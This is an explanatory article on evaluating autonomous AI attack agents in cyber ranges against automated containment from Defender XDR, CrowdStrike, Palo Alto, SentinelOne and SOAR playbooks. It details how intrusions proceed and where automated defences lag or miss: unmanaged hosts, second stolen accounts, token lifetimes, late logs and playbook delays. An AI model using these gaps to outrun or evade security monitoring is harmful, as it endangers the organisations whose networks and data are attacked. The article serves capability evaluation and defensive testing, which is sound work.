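# Testing AI attack agents against vendors' automated response and containment

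## What automated response is and why it is used as a test opponent

Automated response means that security software acts against a suspected attack without waiting for a person. It may cut a laptop off from the network, suspend a user's account or block an internet address. Many organisations run products that do this, sometimes simply because the vendor ships them that way. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reports that full automation is the default in Microsoft Defender XDR, the market leader among products that guard individual computers.

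AI evaluators also use these products as opponents in tests. They want to know whether a model could break into a company's network by itself, so they build an AI attack agent, which is a model equipped with tools and a control program to carry out an intrusion in a test. An evaluator might type one instruction, such as "copy the customer database", and the agent then runs commands until it succeeds or its budget runs out. The agent works inside a cyber range, a network of real or virtual machines used only for attack and defence tests. The range could copy a small firm's office network, with a web server, a file server and a dozen PCs, but no real customers. To give the agent an opponent, the evaluator installs a security product on those machines and turns on its automatic actions.

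### One intrusion, from foothold to objective

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion into a range of six machines, made up of two web servers and, behind them, four databases of personal records. The attack agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and started with no network map or passwords.

The agent scanned for machines and services, a stage called reconnaissance. Both web servers ran software with a known flaw, which the agent used to run its own commands there. That gave it a foothold, meaning a first machine inside the network that the intruder controls. The web servers stored digital keys for logging in to other machines, and the agent took them. Stolen credentials like these are valuable because the intruder's next login looks much like an administrator's. The agent used the keys to reach all four databases. Spreading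 from one machine or account to others in this way is called lateral movement. The objective was to collect six "flags", small marker files that prove an attacker got in, and with nobody defending the network the agent had all six in under 30 minutes.

Larger ranges follow the same course in more steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones and ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database.

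A defender can step in at several points. Prevention comes first. If someone had updated the web software, the agent would have needed another way in, and if someone had changed the databases' default passwords, the stolen keys would have been less useful. Detection has to catch what prevention misses. A web server that suddenly opens a command prompt and then logs in to four databases leaves records, which security staff call telemetry, and software can compare those records with normal behaviour. Response is what the defender then does, such as cutting off the web server before the agent reaches the databases.

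Response is most useful after an attacker gains a foothold and before it reaches its objective, and in the six-machine range that interval was shorter than half an hour. People struggle to act that fast. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study by Yang and colleagues in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which about one in ten thousand came from a real attack. An analyst working through that many alerts may well reach the right one after the attacker has taken the data.

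Microsoft describes a real intrusion in which its product acted in time. About half an hour after their activity began, the attackers used a stolen account to try to encrypt machines across the network. The product had already contained the account, and the attempt failed on the machines that ran the product. The attackers tried again later that day with other stolen accounts and failed again. This is a vendor's own success story, so it is weak evidence of how often the product succeeds. The intrusion also shows a limit that matters for testing. The product protected only the machines it was installed on, and the attackers launched the encryption from a machine without it.

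### The products and what they do

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each machine that records activity, raises alerts and can block that activity or isolate the machine. If a bookkeeper opens a fake invoice that starts a command-line program, the EDR software on the laptop records the event, alerts the security team and may stop the program.

Extended detection and response (XDR) combines signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud services into one incident. In the bookkeeper's case, XDR would group the arrival of the fake invoice, the strange program on the laptop and a login to the bookkeeper's account from another country ten minutes later. Which systems an XDR product can act on depends on what else the customer has installed. Microsoft's Defender XDR requires the company's endpoint product to contain a device automatically, and a further product, Sentinel, to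 act on outside services such as Okta, which manages logins, or Amazon's cloud.

Auto-containment is when a security product cuts off a machine, account or address without waiting for a person. For example, if the PC at a hotel's reception desk starts encrypting shared files at three in the morning, the product disconnects it while the IT staff are asleep. Microsoft lists two such actions for Defender XDR: "device contain" blocks communication to and from a suspicious device, and "disable user" suspends a compromised account. The security team still has to clean up, but containment is meant to limit the attack and give them more time, according to Microsoft's description of the small-business version.

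Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs prepared response steps across several security tools. For example, when an employee reports a phishing email, the software looks up the sender, deletes the same message from other mailboxes and opens a ticket. It follows a playbook, a written sequence of steps with conditions and sometimes a human approval. A playbook for a lost laptop might lock the owner's account immediately but require a manager's approval before wiping the disk. Organisations often run SOAR alongside security information and event management (SIEM), which collects and analyses logs. The Australian government guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) distinguishes the two by automated response, which only SOAR performs.

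For a tester, the important difference between a playbook and auto-containment is how much of the logic the customer can see. The customer can open a playbook and see why a particular step ran, but mostly cannot inspect how the vendor's auto-containment software weighs the evidence.

### Choosing an opponent for the agent

The cheapest opponent is a set of fixed rules that the evaluator writes, such as blocking any address that scans too many machines or ending the run when the agent touches a honeypot, a decoy machine that no honest user has reason to visit. Anyone can read these rules and repeat the test exactly. They can also reveal a good deal. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of practice networks, current agents triggered honeypots and left warning signals when they faced defences. But an agent that gets past such rules has beaten only what the evaluator thought of, and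 probably no company runs that exact defence. Open-source security tools are somewhat closer to what companies run, though Prinos and Brush point out that the common ones, such as Wazuh and Velociraptor, also follow rules that an operator sets. Some evaluators, including Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, have a second AI model run the defence. That opponent adapts during the run, but it is also the evaluator's own construction.

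Human defenders come closest to what an intruder meets at a well-guarded organisation, because they get suspicious, change their minds and ring colleagues. But they are expensive, and they learn from each run, which makes later runs a different test. Tests with human defenders are therefore small. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared trained software defenders with five people with experience of reading logs. Three of them faced one attack strategy and two faced another, and all five could use only a single dashboard and a web form of preset actions. Five people are too few to give a reliable average, and the form ruled out most of what a real responder would try.

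A vendor's product that responds automatically avoids several of these problems. According to figures cited by Prinos and Brush, the six vendors that the research firm Gartner ranks as leaders hold 57.7% of the enterprise market, so a result against one of their products is relevant to many real networks. The product also reacts at machine speed at any hour, and evaluators can run it repeatedly without keeping analysts on duty. Prinos and Brush, who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, tested their employer's automated attack product, NodeZero, against Defender XDR in a lab of eight machines. They collected 20 attack runs of about one to two hours each.

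Their study is also the best evidence of this choice's drawbacks. Defender XDR lets operators set the automation level and exclude accounts, but it doesn't show how it reaches individual decisions. An evaluator can see that it contained an account but can only guess why. In these tests, it contained essentially only the account through which NodeZero first got in, and not the others that NodeZero used.

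The product's behaviour also changed during the study. Two baseline runs with the same settings, two days apart, produced 111 and then 991 containment events, and new types of containment action appeared in the same period. Prinos and Brush attribute the change to the vendor's automation rather than to their own configuration. Alerts left over from earlier runs probably explain part of it. They raised the machines' risk scores, and in early trials the product then shut down later attacks almost as soon as they began. Once the team cleared the old alerts thoroughly between runs, the baseline counts were much lower. These changes make it hard to repeat an experiment on a vendor's product under the same conditions.

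Testers may also have to pay for a higher-tier licence. Prinos and Brush left one blocking feature out of their study because they could not control it programmatically without one.

Commercial products can also be weak opponents. When AISI ran AI agents against a staging copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. Karantzas and Patsakis, cited by Prinos and Brush, tried four attack scenarios on eleven commercial EDR products and found that most neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

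### Why undefended ranges have stopped being enough

For some years evaluators could leave out automated response, because an undefended network was hard enough. AISI describes its ranges as expert-built chains of hosts and vulnerabilities, without active defenders, defensive tools or any penalty for setting off alerts. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. A newer Claude Mythos then cleared every attack simulation AISI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

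Once two models both finish a range every time, success rate, the main measurement, no longer shows which is stronger, though speed and cost may still differ. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found the same trend with a weaker model, which captured between 41% and 100% of what there was to capture across their undefended ranges and took full control of the professional-grade ones.

An undefended range also doesn't penalize an agent for being noisy, which was a limitation even before scores reached the top. An agent that repeatedly tries to log in to every machine gets the same score as one that makes a single careful login, although in a company with working EDR the noisy agent might lose its foothold within minutes. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

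Active opposition lowers attackers' scores. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders to their ranges, the attacker's success fell to between 0% and 55%. This is limited evidence for using defended ranges, because only one model attacked in the defended runs. The experiment therefore cannot show that defences help distinguish between strong attackers, and a range cannot do so if every attacker scores zero or every attacker scores full marks. The defenders also had large advantages, including administrative passwords and, in the professional-grade ranges, a 30-minute head start.

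Evaluators can make tests harder in other ways. The security company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the top tier. The test separates the two models well, but finding flaws is a different skill from keeping a foothold while a defender tries to remove it. AISI hardened the network instead. Its Zero Energy range has no planted way in and runs automated endpoint protection, but has no human or AI responders. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an older one always failed. A hardened range can therefore separate one generation of models from the next, but the best models may all solve it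 soon afterwards.

### What the evaluator has to decide

An evaluator who uses vendor automation first chooses a product and then its settings. AISI's silent alerting system shows the risk of choosing whichever product is cheapest to install. The most important setting is the automation level, which determines what the product may do alone and what needs approval. Prinos and Brush kept the vendor's default of full automation because a lab with automation switched off might not resemble a real company.

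The range needs real accounts for the product to suspend and a deliberate choice about whether to leave any machines without the software, since real intruders look for those. Scoring requires a definition of a pass, normally that the agent reaches its stated objective with automated response on. It also requires a control arm with automated response off or in log-only mode, where rules record what they would have blocked but block nothing. Without a control arm, testers can't distinguish an agent that the product stopped from one that failed because it could not find the database.

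The last decision is which claim the result should support, though it is better to make this decision before the others. To claim that a model could get through the defences of an ordinary mid-sized firm, an evaluator needs to test it against a common product at common settings, even though the product's logic is hidden. If the claim is that the model is a better attacker than last year's, the opponent has to stay the same between the two tests. A simple set of fixed rules may then work better than a product whose containment count can rise ninefold in two days.

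## How endpoint products decide to isolate a machine or an account

An endpoint product can block a single action, for example by stopping a program that tries to read stored passwords. The attacker still has the machine and the account, and can try something else a moment later. The product can also contain the machine or the account by cutting it off. Mistaken containment can leave an honest user unable to work for an afternoon, which is more disruptive than having one program blocked. Vendors therefore want stronger evidence before they let a product contain anything, and the attacker has more time to act while the product gathers it.

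Microsoft calls auto-containment in Defender XDR "automatic attack disruption". According to a configuration guide by Appel, it is on by default once the customer meets all the prerequisites.

### From separate signals to a decision

Microsoft describes attack disruption in three stages. First, the software joins related signals into one incident. In the previous section's example of the bookkeeper's fake invoice, it can link the records because they share a laptop or an account. Second, it identifies the assets that the attacker controls and uses to spread, which in that example are probably the laptop and the account. Third, it acts on those assets.

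Microsoft weighs the evidence with several kinds of machine learning, including graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models. It doesn't publish how it combines their outputs.

Microsoft does publish a threshold of 99% confidence or higher. Confidence here means a detector's precision, which is the share of its hits that turn out to be real attacks. A detector is a component that recognises a particular pattern of attack. If a detector at the threshold fired 1,000 times across Microsoft's customers, about 990 hits would be real attacks and ten would be mistakes.

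Precision leaves out the attacks a detector misses. A product could meet the 99% standard while containing only the most obvious 10% of intrusions, so the figure is not the chance that Defender will stop an agent. Microsoft also calculates it from its own data, and its own models and experts decide which detections were real.

Microsoft first runs new detectors in an audit mode to check their accuracy before broad release. It releases those that pass to customers gradually and keeps re-evaluating them. This is good engineering for customers, but it makes testing harder because the detectors can change between two runs. This is consistent with the shifting behaviour that Prinos and Brush saw in their lab.

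### Why products wait for several signals

One suspicious act is rarely enough to justify isolating a machine, because false warnings can far outnumber real attacks. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and legitimate work triggers a certain warning on ten of them each day, perhaps because technicians scan the network. Over 100 days, that makes 1,000 false warnings. If an attacker breaks into one machine in that period, a product that isolated machines on this warning alone would act wrongly 1,000 times and correctly once.

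If the product waits until one machine sets off two unrelated warnings on the same day, each as common as the first, legitimate work will still trigger containment about ten times in 100 days. If it waits for three, legitimate work will trigger containment about once in 1,000 days. Ten real attacks occur in that time, so about ten in eleven containments would be correct. Requiring a fourth warning raises that share above 99%.

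The numbers are invented, and they overstate how well the method works because legitimate activity often triggers several warnings together. A technician repairing a server may scan the network, run scripts and log in to six machines within an hour. For real products, each extra signal is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than this calculation suggests, and they have to consider the kinds of signals as well as the number.

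The balance also differs between machines. Microsoft argues that critical systems produce fewer harmless events, so each detection there is more likely to be a real threat. An agent that touches a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a Windows network, may have less time before containment than one that stays on an ordinary laptop.

### What each action cuts off

Once the software has picked an asset, it can take several actions. This table draws on Microsoft's current documentation. A "managed" machine is one that runs the Defender for Endpoint software.

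| Action | What it cuts off | What stays open | Main prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate device | Most of the machine's own network traffic | The link to Microsoft's security services, traffic the customer has exempted, and activity on the machine itself | A managed workstation |
| Contain device | Traffic between the suspect machine and managed machines | Its traffic with unmanaged machines and outside addresses | Device discovery set to "standard"; managed Windows machines to enforce the block |
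| Contain IP address | Traffic between that address and managed machines | Its traffic with everything else | Managed Windows machines to enforce the block |
| Contain user | The account's network logins, file access and remote sessions on managed machines | Unmanaged machines and cloud services | A recent enough version of the Defender software on supported Windows machines |
| Disable user | New logins wherever the company's account directory controls access | Sessions that are already open, at least for a time | For accounts on the company's own servers, a Defender for Identity sensor on the domain controller |

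The actions against machines differ mainly in where the block takes effect. Isolation happens on the compromised machine, where the Defender software drops nearly all traffic, so it only works if that software is installed. If an intruder plugs a personal laptop without it into a meeting-room socket, Defender can't switch off the laptop's network connection. Containment instead lets every managed PC in the building drop traffic to and from the laptop, though the laptop can still reach an unmanaged printer or an old server. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the block on a newly contained device can take up to five minutes to reach the managed machines. If the device changes its address, the block can take up to another five minutes to follow it.

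Defender falls back to blocking a machine's address when it has not discovered the machine or does not manage it. Only attack disruption can start this block, but an operator can undo it.

Automatic isolation is the newest of these actions. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reported the preview in May 2026. The action covers only managed workstations, not servers, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Defender can now automatically isolate compromised devices during active attacks*. Evaluators need to account for this when they design a range, since automatic isolation would not have applied to any machine in the range of two web servers and four databases that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used.

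On critical servers, Defender blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic so that the servers can keep working. If it isolated a company's domain controller, nobody could log in, which might do more harm than the attack. Because the block is partial, an agent on a domain controller may keep some of its access after containment.

Accounts raise a similar question of where the block takes effect. To contain a user, Defender sends a policy to every managed machine, and each machine then enforces it separately. Microsoft lists the controls that such a policy can include:

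- refusing some or all sign-ins by the account;
- blocking its access to files from another machine;
- filtering the remote commands that attackers use to steal passwords or start programs elsewhere;
- ending sessions that the account has already opened.

Each machine applies the containment policy itself, so containment still works if the attacker has taken over the domain controller. That attacker could re-enable an account disabled in the central directory. But containing a user does nothing on machines without the software, while disabling the account also stops new logins on those machines if the logins rely on the directory. Defender can use both methods, and when an account exists on the company's servers and in Microsoft's cloud directory, it disables both copies.

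When a prerequisite is missing, the action never happens, and a careless tester may conclude that the agent evaded it. Microsoft's documentation gives the minimum software version for containing a user as 8470 on one page and 8740 on another. Someone presumably swapped two digits, so the higher number is the safer choice. The same documentation warns about housekeeping scripts that re-enable the accounts of all current employees. Such a script could re-enable an account the attacker is using in the middle of an attack.

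### How containment ends

Defender tags the incident as disrupted and labels each contained machine or suspended account. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that an operator can select the asset and release the device or re-enable the user. Microsoft advises investigating and fixing the problem before doing either.

Some containment also ends automatically. Isolation has a time limit, and Defender releases a contained user within five days. Both limits reduce the damage from mistaken containment, but an evaluator who pauses a test for six days may find that the agent's stolen account works again.

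CSO Online also reported a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training and research body, that an attacker could, under certain conditions, use the automatic function against an organisation's legitimate accounts.

### What other vendors' products do alone

Other large vendors also sell products that respond automatically. These products tend to block individual actions on their own but leave the customer to decide when to isolate a whole machine.

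CrowdStrike's *Stop Remote Ransomware Attacks with Falcon Endpoint Security* (2025) describes a feature that stops ransomware from encrypting shared folders over the network. It is off by default, and the customer enables it with one tick box. If a stolen account then begins to encrypt files from another machine, the software on the file server blocks that remote user from writing, changing or deleting files in the server's shared folders, without consulting the cloud first. CrowdStrike's internal tests found that it could act in under a second. The account otherwise keeps working, so an agent that only read files would probably be unaffected.

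CrowdStrike can also contain a whole machine. Cyware's *CrowdStrike Falcon 3.0.0* describes this action as stopping all network traffic except to CrowdStrike's cloud and to addresses the customer has permitted. Customers build workflows to trigger such responses automatically. CrowdStrike's *Fusion SOAR* lists detections and incidents among the events that can start a workflow. CrowdStrike's *How to Scale SOC Automation with Falcon Fusion SOAR* advises teams to begin with a single well-understood workflow and test it before it goes live.

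Palo Alto Networks' software on each machine follows the chain of programs behind a suspicious act. If an email attachment opens a script and the script starts a password stealer, the software can end the whole chain rather than just the last program. The company's *Set up malware prevention profiles* also describes an optional response to attacks from another machine, in which the software closes the connection and blocks the remote address. That block applies only on the machine under attack, so the attacker can still try other machines.

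Isolation requires a rule that the customer writes, such as "isolate the machine whenever an alert is critical". These rules need a Pro licence and exclude most low-severity alerts, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Automation rules*, which covers version 3 of the product. The customer must also choose which machine the rule isolates. Palo Alto Networks' *Automation rule actions* lists two options, the machine where the suspicious activity started and the remote machine named in the alert. The wrong choice could isolate the victim while the attacker carries on. Administrators can also cap how many machines the rules may isolate in a given number of hours, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Automation settings*. In a test with a low cap, an agent that spread quickly might reach more machines than the rules could isolate.

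SentinelOne shows customers how confident it is in its detections. A glossary from the reseller Sherweb distinguishes "malicious" detections, which the software is confident enough to act on, from "suspicious" ones, which usually need human review. Guardz's *Mitigation and Threat Actions*, which reproduces SentinelOne's documentation from August 2024, explains that a policy set to Protect deals with threats automatically, while one set to Detect does not. The software can stop processes, quarantine files, undo changes and, on Windows, restore the machine to a saved state. Disconnecting the machine from the network is a separate option that customers can turn on for threats the software has not dealt with. Guardz's *Creating SentinelOne Single-event Custom Rules* explains that customers can also write detection rules that disconnect any matching machine.

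Vendors have good reason to be cautious about automatic isolation. Elastic also lets customers attach isolation to a detection rule, but warns in *Automated response actions* that automatic isolation can disrupt legitimate users and critical business processes. Even a narrow block can cause confusion. In *Endpoint Blocked IP Addresses*, the forum user DennisHager described a penetration test in which Palo Alto Networks' software blocked an internal address. The user found no mention of the block in the incident or the alert, and learned of it only when the customer still couldn't connect after the team had closed the incident.

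These differences affect what a test result means. An evaluator who installs CrowdStrike's or Palo Alto Networks' product and writes no rules is mostly testing whether it blocks individual actions. If the agent then reaches its objective, the result shows little about how it would cope with isolation, because isolation was never switched on. An evaluator who uses Defender with all its prerequisites in place is testing containment from the first run.

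### The race between containment and the attack

Containment helps only if it takes effect before the attacker finishes. Microsoft has published a timeline of automatic isolation at QNET, a direct-selling company where a user had opened a malicious file. Two detection engines raised alerts in the same second, at 09:23:20. The software decided to isolate the machine 102 seconds later, began isolating it 14 seconds after that, and finished in another 12 seconds. The whole process took 128 seconds, about four-fifths of which passed before the software made the decision.

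Microsoft says the software chose isolation because the alerts came from a single machine, malicious code was already running there, and there was no sign of movement to other machines. It also says it saw no further malicious activity afterwards.

The 128 seconds start at the first alert, though, and an attack can begin well before that. Microsoft says in one place that the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, and in another that it happened at about 09:23:20. If the earlier time is right, the attacker had at least a minute more than 128 seconds. This is also a single incident, which Microsoft chose to promote a new feature, so it shows that the product can act within about two minutes but not how often it does.

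In a slower, hypothetical attack, an AI agent starts on a receptionist's laptop and tries to copy a customer database. All the machines are managed. The agent carries out suspicious acts at minutes 0, 4, 9, 15 and 20. At minute 9, the product detects with confidence that the agent is using a technician's stolen account, and containment of that account takes effect at minute 12.

| Minute | Event | If the agent has one stolen account | If it also has a second |
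|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent scans the network from the laptop | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 4 | Agent reads passwords stored on the laptop | Finds the technician's | Also finds the backup system's |
| 9 | Agent logs in to the file server as the technician; product reaches confidence | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 12 | Containment of the technician's account takes effect | Agent loses the file server | Agent loses the file server |
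| 15 | Agent tries to log in to the database server | Fails | Succeeds with the backup account |
| 20 | Agent tries to copy the database | Never gets this far | Succeeds unless the product has contained the backup account too |

With one stolen account, the agent cannot complete the last two steps and fails, but it still has three minutes on the file server after the product's verdict. If the objective were a document on that server, the agent could copy it at minute 10, and the run would end with both a successful theft and a correct containment.

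The agent's speed also affects whether containment comes in time. Suppose the agent performs the same five steps one minute apart, and the product again reaches high confidence at the third step and needs three minutes to act. The third step now comes at minute 2 and containment at minute 5, one minute after the agent copies the database, even though the product detected the attack just as well as before. Software attackers can keep up that pace for as long as their tools and the network allow, so they may finish the intrusion during a delay that seems short to a human analyst.

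When the agent switches to a second account, the product has to assess that account too. At the original pace, the agent first uses the backup account at minute 15 and copies the database at minute 20. The product still takes three minutes to apply containment, so it has to reach enough confidence about the backup account before minute 17. That may well happen in time, because the login comes from a laptop already linked to the incident. But a backup system's account logs in to many servers every night, so the software might need more evidence before treating this login as hostile.

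Isolating the laptop at minute 12 would have helped more. The agent was working through that machine, so it could not have used either account once the laptop was cut off, unless it had already set up another way into the network. But isolating only the laptop would leave the technician's password valid for an agent with a foothold elsewhere. Microsoft therefore recommends taking the two actions together.

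### When real attackers changed accounts

Microsoft's published example of attackers switching accounts is the ransomware attack from the previous section, in which the attackers failed to encrypt protected machines using a contained account. In June 2023, they targeted an industrial engineering company with Akira ransomware on a Sunday evening, when security teams are often short-staffed. They scanned the network, moved between machines by remote desktop and tried to disable the tamper-protected security software. Some of this activity was on managed database servers, where it was very unusual and set off several alerts.

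Because of that early noise, Defender classified the account as compromised before the attackers tried to encrypt anything with it, and contained the account. The attackers then repeated the same sequence with other stolen accounts, and Defender contained those too.

The case shows that the product can contain a second account, at least when the attackers repeat the behaviour that gave away the first. Microsoft doesn't say how long the later containments took or how close the attackers came to succeeding, and a vendor is unlikely to publish a case in which switching accounts worked. But in Prinos and Brush's lab runs, Defender contained essentially only the first account. Their employer sells the attack tool, so they too had an interest in the outcome, but they report a series of runs rather than one chosen success. It is safest for a tester to assume that a second account sometimes works,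 and to include one in the range for the agent to find.

Microsoft describes another attack, on a medical research lab in August 2023, that shows what can remain after a successful containment. At about 4 a.m. on a Friday, attackers working from an unmanaged machine reset the password of the main administrator account. Within minutes they were scanning for shared folders. They also opened a remote session on a managed database server and ran password-stealing tools there. Defender then contained the account, and every machine that supported the feature blocked the account's access to shared files.

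The lab's security staff still had to end the attackers' sessions on two servers and disable the account in the central directory. The lab did not use Defender for Identity, which could have disabled the account automatically, and containment did not gain the ability to end open remote desktop sessions until the following month. An AI agent tested against the August version of the product, with no staff on duty, might have kept working through those two sessions.

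## How security orchestration playbooks turn an alert into an action

At the medical research lab, staff still had manual work to do after containment. An organisation can plan such follow-up in advance by writing a playbook. SOAR software can send commands to the account directory, the firewall and the ticketing system, so a playbook can act on systems that the endpoint product doesn't protect.

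The vendor supplies the software and some templates, but the customer has to choose which alerts start each playbook, connect the tools and grant permissions. Microsoft Sentinel, for example, collects logs and runs playbooks, but Microsoft says it can't run any playbook until the customer gives it explicit permission.

A playbook runs only on alerts that match its trigger. If an AI agent copies a database and sets off only alerts that no playbook covers, the agent succeeds without any playbook running.

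### The parts of a playbook

The standards body OASIS publishes CACAO, a common format for playbooks, so that organisations can share them between products. Under *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, steps can run one after another or in parallel, repeat in a loop, or branch on a condition. A step can also be an instruction to a person, such as "disconnect the machines from the network".

A playbook starts when its trigger event occurs. In Sentinel, the trigger can be a new alert, a new incident or a change to an existing incident, and the customer can narrow it, for instance to high-severity incidents. In the enrichment step, the playbook then looks up facts that the alert lacks. If a payroll clerk's account has logged in from an unfamiliar address, it might check whether the clerk has administrator rights or whether anyone has reported the address for earlier attacks. Conditions based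 on those facts determine which branch runs. If the playbook has an approval step, it waits there for a person's answer.

The action is the step that changes something, such as disabling a clerk's account. The record shows what the playbook did and when, which an evaluator will need after a test. Reversal restores the account. The CACAO playbook standard treats reversal as part of remediation, the work of returning systems to normal, but leaves each playbook's author to decide how to undo earlier steps.

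Playbook authors can also set a time limit for each step and specify what happens if it fails. CACAO offers a ready-made limit of 60 seconds. If the author sets no limit, the standard only recommends that the software impose a maximum, so a step that gets no response could hold up every later step.

### A playbook for a stolen account

Microsoft publishes a sample playbook for a user whose account an attacker may have taken over. The version below adds a lookup, a condition, a final record and a reversal. Here, an AI agent has a payroll clerk's password and is using it from an IP address outside the company to download files from SharePoint, Microsoft's online file store. Timing starts when Defender raises an alert. The delays in steps 1, 6 and 8 come from Microsoft's documentation, and the other times are illustrative.

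1. **Trigger, up to 10 minutes.** Defender creates an incident and passes it to Sentinel, where a rule starts the playbook. If the rule looks for a particular incident title and Defender has given the incident a different one, the playbook never starts.
2. **Enrichment, 20 seconds.** The playbook looks up the clerk's role and the address's reputation. It can stall here if the outside reputation service doesn't answer.
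3. **Condition, under a second.** If the company recognises the address, the playbook closes the incident. Otherwise it continues. This is the wrong branch for an agent working from a hijacked office PC, because the company recognises that address.
4. **Ticket and message, 10 seconds.** The playbook opens a ticket and posts in the security team's chat channel. If the ticketing system rejects the request and the author wrote no failure path, the playbook may stop before it has protected anything.
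5. **Approval, 2 minutes 30 seconds.** Two senior administrators receive an email with "Block" and "Ignore" buttons, and the playbook waits for a reply. At night it may wait until morning. If an administrator assumes that the clerk is on holiday and chooses "Ignore", the playbook closes the incident.
6. **Action, seconds to send but up to an hour to take full effect.** The playbook disables the clerk's cloud account and tells the firewall to block the address. The agent may keep its access for a while because it has already logged in.
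7. **Record, a few seconds.** The playbook adds the approver's name and the actions taken to the ticket. If it leaves fields blank, investigators may not be able to tell which step failed.
8. **Reversal, up to 40 minutes.** After resetting the password, an administrator re-enables the account and removes the firewall block. If the administrator forgets the firewall, the old block may interfere with the next test run.

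With these times, the playbook sends its commands 13 minutes after the alert, but the agent may not lose access immediately. When someone logs in, Microsoft's login service issues an access token, a temporary digital pass that lasts an hour by default. SharePoint can reject a disabled user's token early, but Microsoft warns that this can take up to 15 minutes and works only with programs that support the feature. The agent might therefore keep downloading until minute 28, or until minute 73 if its program doesn't support early rejection and it renewed its token just before the playbook acted. The agent in the six-machine range finished its whole intrusion in less than 30 minutes.

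The firewall block doesn't help here because traffic between an outside address and SharePoint never passes through the company's firewall. Disabling the cloud account may not close a matching account on the company's own servers. For companies that have both, Microsoft advises administrators to disable each one, reset the server account's password twice and revoke the tokens that let programs renew their access. Some applications also issue their own session tokens, which Microsoft's login service can't cancel directly. *Response Actions for Entra ID*, which documents the security company Red Canary's playbook actions for Microsoft accounts, notes that a forced password reset does not log the user out and recommends clearing the user's sessions too.

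Removing the approval step would save only two and a half minutes during the day, but it could save hours at night. Vendors publish examples with and without approval. In another Microsoft example, the playbook blocks a user who signs in anonymously through the Tor browser, with no approval step listed before the block.

Other playbooks can add to the delay. *Microsoft Sentinel Automation Tips & Tricks* (BenjiSec, 2022) explains that Sentinel starts the playbooks for an incident one at a time. It starts the next when the current one finishes or after two minutes, whichever comes first, so a tenth playbook may start 18 minutes after the first. If a customer puts nine slow notification playbooks ahead of the one that disables accounts, the attacker gets most of those 18 minutes as extra time to use the account.

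### When alerts arrive late or change

The ten-minute limit in step 1 applies to incidents from Defender. Sentinel can also create alerts itself by searching the logs it collects, which adds a delay before the playbook can start. According to Microsoft, ordinary scheduled searches run five minutes behind events to allow for records that arrive late. A faster type runs every minute with a two-minute delay, but each customer can have only 50 of them.

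Searches can miss records that arrive even later. Microsoft warns of this in its guidance on late-arriving logs. Suppose a search runs every five minutes, and at 10:10 it covers events from 10:00 to 10:05. The agent logs in at 10:04, but the record doesn't arrive until 10:12. The next search, at 10:15, covers 10:05 to 10:10. Neither search finds the login, so no playbook starts, even though the record is now in the system.

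Microsoft cautions that Defender may merge alerts from several sources into one incident, so a playbook may receive data that its author did not expect. A playbook written to disable "the user in the incident" might then receive three users, two of them innocent. Defender also sends Sentinel only the most recent change when an incident changes several times within five to ten minutes. An AI agent that completes several steps in that time may cause several changes, and a playbook that depends on an earlier change might not start.

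### What tests of SOAR tools have found

*Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022) reports the first hands-on study of commercial SOAR tools, run at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The US Navy funded the work as a competition with a $750,000 prize. *A Mathematical Framework for Evaluation of SOAR Tools with Limited Survey Data* (2021) describes an earlier round, in which security staff rated the products from demonstration videos. Six of the products then went into a practice network of about 50 virtual machines. There, 24 people, 21 of them Navy analysts, investigated prepared alerts with and without the tools.

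The vendors worked under favourable conditions. They received the investigation procedures in advance, had 13 working days to prepare and installed their own products. Most products needed two to four hours of customisation, but some needed many more hours before their basic functions worked. Even after a week of help from the research team, some could not exchange data correctly with the other security tools. Two of the six products saved analysts no time on average, and both had the lowest rating for connecting to data sources.

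Among the six products, those with higher ratings for playbook setup tended to do worse on measures of efficiency. Six products are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a good reason to run a playbook from start to finish before testing an agent against it.

When everything worked, the products checked a suspicious file almost instantly by automating the whole chain, while analysts usually took about 15 minutes by hand. But every product produced less accurate and less complete tickets than analysts working without one, partly because the software filled in some fields inconsistently. Participants had named automation as the feature they most wanted before the study, but after using the products, several worried about too much of it, and one asked to review tickets before the software closed them.

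The researchers also cut the internet connection and started a malware investigation. Only one product both completed its playbook and warned about the failed lookups. Three started but stalled, one of them without an error message. Another finished but gave a wrong result, and the last, which ran in the cloud, couldn't start.

An evaluator testing an AI agent may cut the range off from the internet to keep the agent away from real systems. If the playbook relies on outside services, this could also disable it, and the agent would then appear to have beaten a defence that wasn't working. The evaluator could instead let the SOAR software reach a short list of outside services while the agent's machines stay cut off, or run copies of those services inside the range.

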